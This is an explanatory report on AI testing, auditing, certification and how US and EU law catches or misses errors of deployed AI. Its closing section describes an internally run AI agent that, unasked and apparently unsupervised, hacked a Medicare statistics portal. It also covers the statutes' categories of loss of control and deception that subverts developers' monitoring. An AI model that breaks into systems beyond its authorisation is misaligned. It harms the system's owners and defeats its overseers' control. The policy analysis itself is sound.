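# Private testing, auditing and third-party evaluation alongside AI regulation

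## Who checks AI systems, and what each kind of check can show

AI errors range from a biased score or a false answer to a software agent acting without permission. The companies that build and sell AI systems look for these errors, as do outside testers, auditors and public authorities. Much of this work is private. Companies test their own models before release, pay specialists to attack them and sometimes let outside organisations examine them. Legislators decide which of these checks are compulsory. In public debate, people often use "testing", "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" interchangeably, although these activities rest on different evidence and support different conclusions.

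A hospital might buy software from a vendor to help with triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. Patients type their symptoms into a tablet, the tool recommends a level of urgency, and a nurse sees the recommendation. Instead of training its own AI, the vendor rents access to a large developer's general-purpose model, which can handle almost any kind of text. All three organizations therefore share responsibility. The developer shapes what the model can do, the vendor writes the instructions and filters around it, and the hospital decides who uses the tool and what happens when the nurse disagrees with it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim and Lai, 2026) proposes an outside review that includes a matrix of these responsibilities at each stage of the system's life. Without such a list, it is easy to commission a check of the wrong party.

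### The checker and the thing checked

The terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" come from conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements (in product law, usually before sale). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) classifies checks by the checker's relation to the object being checked. The object's provider performs a first-party check, as when a developer tests its own model or a vendor tests its own tool. Someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a hospital that uses the tool, performs a second-party check. Someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object performs a third-party check.

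Under ISO's definitions, a consultant whom the vendor hires and controls is still carrying out a first-party check. ISO lists regulators among its examples of second parties because they act on behalf of consumers, though most people would think of a regulator as an outsider. In AI policy, "third party" often means any assessor other than the developer or its customer, which is looser than ISO's definition and does not prove independence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a survey and proposal covering the most capable models, found that outside evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. It therefore matters who paid for an outside report and who could have stopped its publication.

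It matters just as much whether the checker examined the model, the product or the organisation. The model is the trained system that the developer rents out. The product is that model plus the vendor's instructions, filters and screens, as actual users use it. The organisation is the company behind either one, including its staff, procedures and security. A check of the model might ask whether it recognises an asthma attack from a written description. A check of the product might ask whether the tool sends the right patients through from a crowded waiting room, and a check of the organisation might ask whether the vendor would notice if an update made the tool worse.

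### Seven checks on one triage tool

The first checks are the developer's own evaluations, where an evaluation is any measurement of what a model or system does or can do, with or without a pass mark. The developer can examine a system more fully than anyone else because it can test unreleased versions, switch off safeguards and consult the training data. To test medical ability, it might use exam questions or written cases that doctors have graded. The result is a score on those questions and cases. Outsiders must trust the developer's choice of tests and its account of the results, but Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

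The vendor and the hospital can also test a system, using data closer to the setting where it will be used. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), for example, used a hospital's own records. It compared the urgency levels chosen by seven general-purpose models with those physicians had assigned to 39,375 past patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. The best models matched the physicians in 61.7% of cases. Even a test this large measures agreement with physicians, who can be wrong, and past records cannot show how patients would have described their symptoms to a machine.

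Red-teaming is testing by people or programs that try to make the system fail. Red-teamers may be employees, contractors or outsiders, and their evidence is the system's response to inputs they expected to cause trouble. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report the kind of failure red-teamers look for, although they found it in a controlled experiment. They gave OpenAI's consumer health tool a message from a fictional 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants of the message, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results. A finding like this proves that a failure exists and lets the vendor reproduce it. It doesn't show how often the system fails in ordinary use, and a red team that finds nothing may have lacked skill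 or time.

In an outside evaluation, someone other than the developer picks the method and does the measuring. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, separates three jobs that outsiders do in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirming the developer's tests by rerunning or reviewing them, examining the same safety claim by a different method, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Under ISO's rule, the third job can count as first-party work if the developer controls it.

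Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health independently, through public access. They wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, such as by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who downplayed the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to the emergency department. That 52% error rate is alarming, but it comes from four written cases covering two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned asthma. The tool made no such error on textbook emergencies such as stroke.

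Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much of that rate was due to the test rather than the tool. They used other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. The original test had forced the tool to answer with one of four letters. On the researchers' own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency letter in none of 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in prose. On the four original emergency cases, free text produced more errors. Across six models, under-triage (advice less urgent than the case required) was 17% in the original format and 50% in free text. Every one of those free-text errors was advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as too slow.

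The re-test never examined ChatGPT Health, so its results do not clear that product. They do show that an outside evaluation can only support conclusions about how a particular version answered particular cases when asked in a particular way. Results also depend on the model. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

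An audit starts from a claim or a standard and relies on verification, which means checking whether a particular claim is true. If the vendor states that a nurse reviews every recommendation to send a patient home, an auditor can check a sample of the logs. ISO uses "verification" only for claims about past events or results already obtained. A claim about future use, such as that the tool will suit a children's ward, needs what ISO calls "validation", so a buyer should not read a verification as a validation.

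An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination that ends in a statement about whether the company's claims are accurate or whether it meets a standard. The auditor sets the requirements in advance, then reviews internal records, incident reports and interviews with staff, most of which a tester with public access never sees. How far to rely on the statement depends on how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust. Some proposals express this as a graded assurance level. An audit does not show whether the standard covers the right things. Brundage and colleagues also warn of an "expectations gap" like the one in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud and auditors see their task as more limited.

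A certificate is a third-party assessor's written statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard. In ISO's vocabulary, as published by Slovenia's standards institute (SIST, 2020), a company's statement about itself is a "declaration". The vendor might show the hospital a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The certifier examines documents and working practices, and concludes that the management system conforms to the standard.

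That is little evidence about the tool itself. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) from CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, a certificate of this kind covers the management system, not the organisation as such or its products. For the equivalent certificate in food safety, IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* warns buyers that the company may still have to recall products, that the certificate covers no product, and that the certifier has not verified full compliance with the law. A vendor could hold a valid AI certificate, run an orderly procedure for reviewing errors, and still sell a tool that misses asthma attacks. Products can also be certified, under separate rules, so the hospital needs to check what the certificate covers.

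Jeffries and Reda, writing for the auditing trade, describe accreditation as a formal demonstration that an assessor, such as a certifier, is competent to carry out specific tasks. ISO (2025) has published a standard, ISO/IEC 42006, that sets requirements for certifiers of AI management systems and that accreditation bodies can use to assess them. The accreditation body examines the certifier, and the certifier examines the vendor's management system, but neither has to test the triage tool itself. Accreditation also does not prove that any particular certificate was deserved. Certifiers can operate without accreditation, so a buyer has to ask whether a certifier has it. The web page for IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) now carries a notice that the IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, ceased operations on 1 January 2026. The notice directs readers to the Global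 Accreditation Cooperation.

A regulator's inspector can demand whatever evidence the statute allows, which may include records, a visit to the hospital or reports of past incidents. The inspector can conclude that the vendor or the hospital complied with a rule or broke it, and the regulator can impose consequences that no private assessor can. The inspection does not cover errors that fall outside the rules, however harmful they are. A lack of expertise can also limit inspections. Brundage and colleagues observe that governments typically leave auditing to others, and that most struggle to hire and keep enough specialists to follow the most capable models.

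### Why a sound result does not carry over

A finding can be accurate about what was tested and still mislead readers about what they care about. The best evidence of this concerns the step from model to product. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three models and to 1,298 people in the UK, some of whom used one of those models. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group that mostly relied on internet searches or its own knowledge.

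The researchers then read a sample of 30 conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Across the study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often did not include it in their final answer. Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and a newer one may ask better questions. But users caused some of the failures, and testing a model by itself cannot measure that.

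A safe product does not show that the model underneath is safe, either. Strong filters may keep a model with worrying tendencies harmless inside the triage tool, but another vendor may build on the same model without them. The triage tool's vendor also cannot fully inspect the model it depends on. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system.

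They use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of an organisation as if it stood for the whole. The auditor's finding remains true of what was examined, but it may not apply to the rest. An auditor may examine the flagship product but not a riskier version made for a single customer. The developer may add a tool or relax a filter after the audit. Components that are safe individually may cause harm when combined. The public interface may be well defended while the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are stored on a poorly guarded server. A thief could then steal them and run the model without any safeguards.

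### Four ties between a private check and the law

Some private checks are required by statute. For example, a vendor may be barred from selling a triage tool, or a hospital from using it, until a specified assessor has examined it. Only a legal requirement reaches companies that would rather not be examined. The statute's wording then determines how thorough the check is, because these companies have little reason to buy more scrutiny than the law demands.

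A statute can instead accept a check as evidence of compliance. The law then requires the tool to be safe, fair or well documented, and passing an audit against a recognised standard is one way to show that it is. The statute may require the authority to presume compliance when a tool passes, or only allow it to take the result into account. The check has no such force on its own. SIST notes that a statement of conformity does not in itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee.

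A disclosure rule requires a company to state whether an outsider examined its system, and perhaps how. The company can lawfully answer "no", so the pressure to get an outside examination comes from whoever reads the disclosure, such as a hospital's purchasing department or an insurer. That pressure is weak if nobody reads the disclosure or if every competitor gives the same answer.

No statute requires any of the other checks, but the hospital can still require one in its contract with the vendor and enforce it there. A voluntary audit may also matter in court. Brundage and colleagues argue that it can document, before any harm occurs, that a company took reasonable care. The weakness is that developers of frontier models usually grant outsiders access to non-public information under private contracts, and can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and whether anyone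 publishes the result.

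## Which errors of deployed AI systems the law catches, and which it misses

Most of the law that applies to a faulty AI system predates AI. An employer that rejects too many women is subject to discrimination law whether a manager or a program screened the applicants, and a carmaker has to recall a dangerous car whatever the cause of the danger. Newer statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act, add duties. Private checks are most useful where no authority is likely to look, so before commissioning one it helps to find out which errors these rules already cover.

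### Five questions to ask about an error

1. Does the rule cover this actor? A statute may bind only employers above a certain size, or only the company that sells a system (in EU law, the "provider") and not the organisation that uses it (the "deployer").
2. Does it cover this use? The same software can fall under strict rules in a hospital and almost none on a phone. Often the seller's own description of the product decides the matter.
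3. Does it demand a result or only a process? A company breaks a result rule when the outcome is bad. It can follow every step of a process rule and still sell a faulty tool.
4. Does it act before harm or after? A permit or a review before sale can stop an error from reaching anyone. A lawsuit compensates people it has already hurt, and deters others only if companies expect to lose.
5. Could anyone detect and prove the breach? Someone has to notice the error, connect it to the system and obtain the evidence.

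If a rule covers both the actor and the use, the remaining answers show how much protection it gives. If not, the analysis moves on to the next rule.

### The EU AI Act's risk classes

The AI Act sorts systems by use into four levels of risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices at the highest level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, began to apply in December 2026.

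The next level, high-risk uses, includes CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. "Limited risk" systems have transparency duties. For example, users must be told that a chatbot is a machine. The Act does not regulate the remaining level, "minimal or no risk". Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. These duties mostly concern the provider's procedures. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate and no limit on how far results may differ between groups.

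The European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces the Act's rule on assessment as it stood before the 2026 amendments, prescribes "internal control" for most of the uses listed as high-risk. The provider checks its own system and documents without involving an outside body. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as remote face recognition may need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. A biometrics provider can still assess itself if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications.

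That option may not be available in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then. If the rest do not appear and the Commission issues no common specifications, biometrics companies will have to use an outside body.

AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's own assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body. Where product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product against harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so if the standards or specifications it has applied also cover the AI Act's requirements.

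| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it fully applies the standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
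| Safety components of machinery | Machinery law decides; the Commission must add AI requirements to it | 2 August 2028 |

These dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for listed uses, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026, because the standards and the national authorities were late. As of December 2026, no company has to meet the high-risk duties yet.

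Some companies will not have to meet the duties for years after that. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 would qualify. Software companies change their products often, so many will lose the exemption quickly, but the provider is the first to judge whether a change is significant.

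### A hiring tool that rejects one group more often

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for similar jobs, and a screening tool passes 300 men and 180 women. The women's pass rate is 60% of the men's. Under a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978, any ratio below 80% is a warning sign.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act applies to private employers with at least 15 employees, whatever method they use to hire. It comes close to requiring a nondiscriminatory result, because an applicant who shows that a practice disproportionately excludes one group does not have to prove that the employer intended it. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. EU law has a similar ban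 on indirect discrimination.

These errors are hard to detect because a rejected woman knows only that she got no interview. The employer has the pass rates, and the vendor may have them for hundreds of employers, but neither gains much by publishing them. New York City is unusual in requiring employers to publish such figures. An April 2025 executive order directed US federal agencies to give cases of this kind low priority, which leaves more enforcement to private plaintiffs, who have less power to obtain the data.

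It is also unclear how far the law applies to vendors as well as employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a law to close some of these gaps, then replaced it with a scaled-back version before it took effect. The original law, the 2024 AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205), would have required companies that use AI in important decisions to take steps to prevent discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the Act was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April while a legal challenge continued. The state's attorney general also said he would not enforce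 it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein. The replacement bill was introduced on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 and covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain what part the tool played. The applicant can then correct false personal data and ask a person to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

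These are process duties, and they concern one person at a time. The rejected woman will learn that software scored her, but not that it passed men more often, and she has no right to have the score itself corrected. The ban on discrimination remains in older law, but the new act sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and employer, and it voids contract terms that would shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other.

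Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

The detailed rules were still in draft in late October. The attorney general's department had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The US Chamber of Commerce objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that this statement was not binding and gave businesses no basis for planning. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

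California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, apply only to businesses above certain thresholds and only where software substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a recruiter understands each score, weighs it against other information and has the authority to overrule it, California's rules don't cover the employer, but Colorado's still can.

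### A diagnostic device that gets worse after an update

A hospital uses software that looks for tumours in chest scans. After an update, the software does better on average but misses more tumours in images from one older make of scanner.

For diagnostic software, the law does act before harm occurs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most of it before sale, and in the EU a notified body usually examines it under the Medical Device Regulation. Oversight of updates is weaker. Under FDA rules, the manufacturer itself first decides whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, it generally needs a new review; otherwise, it records its reasoning and releases the update.

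A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes in advance. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but it similarly exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider specified them at the first assessment. Advance plans avoid a full review for each small improvement, but how much safety they provide depends on their tests. A plan that measures only average accuracy would allow this update.

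The AI Act's duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and they may be reduced. The European Union has instructed the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be dropped. Colorado's new act exempts devices under FDA oversight entirely.

US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and hospitals have reporting duties too. But someone first has to suspect the device. Radiologists also miss tumours, so a single miss looks like ordinary human error. The pattern appears only when someone compares miss rates before and after the update for each type of scanner, and one hospital may not have enough cases for that comparison.

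An injured patient in the EU can also claim compensation. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if it was careful. Even if the software was sound when sold, the manufacturer is liable if an update under its control caused the defect or if it failed to supply an update needed for safety.

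The patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. A further presumption can help claimants if the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and they show that a defect was likely. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so the rejected job applicant cannot claim under it.

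### A chatbot that gives false medical advice

Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded this kind of error when ChatGPT Health advised patients in an asthma emergency to see a doctor within a day or two. Whether medical device law applies to a chatbot depends largely on what the company says the product is for. Software sold to diagnose illness is generally a medical device. A general assistant that also answers health questions, with a notice that it does not replace a doctor, will usually fall outside the law, even if many people use it in place of a doctor.

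The AI Act draws a similar line. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so its strict duties will eventually apply to a hospital's triage tool, either as a listed use or as a medical device. When the same model answers the same question on someone's phone, it will normally count as limited risk. Its provider has to disclose that it is a machine, but wrong advice doesn't breach that duty. Colorado's automated-decision act exempts chatbots that nobody markets or sets up for important decisions, as long as a usage policy forbids using them that way, and such a policy is easy to write.

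Consumer protection law covers almost any business, but it is better at catching false claims about a product than errors in the product's output. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records. The state disputed the very low rate of "hallucinations", or invented statements, that the company had advertised. The state would have had a harder case if the company had not advertised a figure.

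That leaves liability for the injury. A user who saved the conversation has better evidence than a job applicant, but would still have to prove that prompt treatment would have helped and that the advice caused the delay. The company may also have replaced the model by the time of a trial, so that nobody can reproduce the answer. European claimants face further uncertainty because the Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, but its preamble says that information is not one. The company could argue that a false sentence is only information, while the patient could argue that software that produces such sentences is defective. No court has yet had the chance to settle the point.

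### A robotaxi that enters a closed road

California requires companies to have a permit to test or run driverless cars on public roads. The state therefore knows who is responsible and can restrict the permit without waiting for a crash.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from all freeways in the state. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. In another incident, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no injuries or collisions,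 but the DMV did not need either to impose the ban.

The restriction covers the permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. The restriction applies only in California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo chose to stop freeway rides in its other markets too, and that the California halt was its second there in 2026.

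US carmakers certify their own vehicles without federal approval before sale, but once they find a safety defect, federal law requires them to report it, recall the vehicles and repair them free of charge. Carscoops, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), reported that one of Waymo's two November recalls had no fix yet. A recall makes a defect public and obliges the company to fix it, but a fix may not exist yet.

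Waymo's overall safety record was no defence. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A car can be safer than a human driver on average and still mishandle roadworks, and the average would not have revealed the problem. Detection was easy because the cars failed in public, in front of other drivers with cameras, whereas a hiring tool's errors happen out of public view.

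### Why errors escape

Small harms spread over many people rarely lead to a legal case. If a chatbot's wrong advice leads 100,000 people to waste $20 each, the total loss is $2 million, but no individual will sue over $20, and EU product liability does not cover the loss. US consumer law recognises that small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, but an agency or a group of claimants must still notice the pattern and pursue it. An agency with less than half of one staff position for this work will find few such patterns.

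The law misses other errors because it classes the use as low-risk. It classifies a product by its intended purpose, which the company largely defines, even though the harm depends on how people actually use it. In 2026 the European Union narrowed one category further by no longer treating an AI component as having a safety function if its only purpose is convenience, user assistance or better performance. Such a component can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. Providers can also decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk in their particular case, though they must document that assessment and register the system.

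Responsibility is harder to assign when a fault arises between supplier and user. A vendor might set a default cut-off score that works well for most employers, and an employer might apply it to a job for which the tool was never tested. Each can blame the other. Under Colorado's act, the developer is liable for discrimination only if the employer used the tool as the developer intended or agreed, so who pays may depend on the wording of the manual and the contract. The EU directive can help injured people by holding the maker of a faulty component liable alongside the maker of the finished product, but again only for the kinds of damage it covers. A private check can catch these faults if it tests the tool as the customer has set it up.

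Rules that depend on a single examination can miss errors caused by changes after approval. The manufacturer may wrongly judge an update to be minor. A model developer may change the model underlying a vendor's product without the vendor noticing. Performance can also decline because the hospital has bought new scanners or its patients have changed. No duty to seek a new assessment arises in that case, because the software is identical to the version that passed. Only continued measurement would reveal the decline, and the company that would have to pay for the repair usually does the measuring.

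The table sorts the four cases by when the law is likely to catch the error, if at all.

| Error | Caught before harm | Caught after harm | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool rejects one group more often | Little at present; in the EU, whatever the provider's own bias checks find from December 2027 | Disparities that a claimant can prove with pass rates | Disparities visible only in data that the employer or vendor keeps private |
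| Diagnostic device gets worse after an update | Faults that appear in a new review, if the maker seeks one | Injuries that someone traces to the device | Updates wrongly judged minor; gradual decline; misses that look like human error |
| Chatbot gives false medical advice | Some faults in products sold for diagnosis | False advertising; serious injuries, if the claimant can prove the cause | Most wrong answers from general assistants, especially those causing small losses |
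| Robotaxi enters a closed road | Repeated incursions, where a permit authority acts before anyone is hurt | Defects that lead to a recall; injuries that lead to a claim | Near misses that nobody records or reports |

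## Which failures of the most capable models the new statutes cover

The rules on hiring tools, medical devices and robotaxis apply to particular products. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed laws that regulate the companies developing the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use those models. These laws make developers plan for very large harms and report certain incidents, but they do little about everyday errors. The three American laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that an AI agent can break into a government computer without clearly triggering a report.

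### Four laws compared

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill from the previous year, SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had its own coverage test, which included training costs above $100 million. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely tracking the other two.

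| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates |
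| What they must publish | A short report on each new model; large developers add a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus the results of a yearly outside audit from 2028 | A summary of the training content; safety documents go to the authorities |
| Reportable incident | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same four | Same four | "Serious incidents", such as a death or serious damage to property |
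| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that one has occurred | 72 hours from having grounds for a reasonable belief that one has occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 |

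In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), as enacted, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

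Every frontier developer, large or not, has to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Only a large developer has to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a model above the 10^26 threshold and lawfully publish nothing about the dangers its own tests had found.

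"Catastrophic risk" has the same core definition in all three states. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
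- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The EU's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and defines harm more broadly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold if they have comparable capabilities or impact, and the developer's revenue is not a condition. Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, with no minimum death toll or financial loss.

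The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by red-teaming), reduce the risks it finds and protect the model against theft. It must also report serious incidents, which include a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A single death can qualify even if nobody lost control of the model. The Act sets no reporting deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets initial deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

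### The Medicare portal breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

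OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message the next day. According to the email, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or personal information.

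The Australian government announced that the OpenAI agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, and Kobie (2026) describes officials as furious in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*.

The Illinois act was not in force in June, but California's was, and the two define a critical safety incident in the same way. Both definitions apply only to frontier models. OpenAI's email mentioned only "an OpenAI model", so this section assumes that it was a frontier model. Neither act requires the harm to occur in the state. An incident qualifies if it meets any one of four criteria.

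One limb applies when someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. It clearly does not apply here, because the agent entered the Australian government's server, not the store of OpenAI's weights, and no one has reported an injury.

Harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" is harder to rule out. The agent's conduct was of a listed kind. Breaking into a server is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI apparently learned of it only weeks later, which suggests that nobody was supervising. But nothing in the published account comes near 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A regulator could argue that "harm" has no minimum here, so a small harm counts if it came from a model that could foreseeably have caused an enormous one. The more natural reading is that a risk of enormous damage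 materialises only when the damage occurs. Even on the regulator's reading, someone would have to show that this agent posed a material risk of a billion-dollar attack, and reading program files on a statistics server is weak evidence of that.

The provision on loss of control also requires death or bodily injury, so it doesn't apply either. Without that requirement, whether it applies would be arguable, because the act doesn't define "loss of control" and an agent that hacks a server on its own initiative may still stop as soon as its developer tells it to.

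Deception is the only category that does not require harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception doesn't count. OpenAI probably could not rely on that exception, because a task about medical spending is not designed to elicit deception, even if it was part of an evaluation.

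It is debatable whether the breach showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agent failed at one target, then broke into another without being asked, which is worrying evidence about what the same model might do elsewhere. But the flaw it used may have been one that any routine scanning program would have found.

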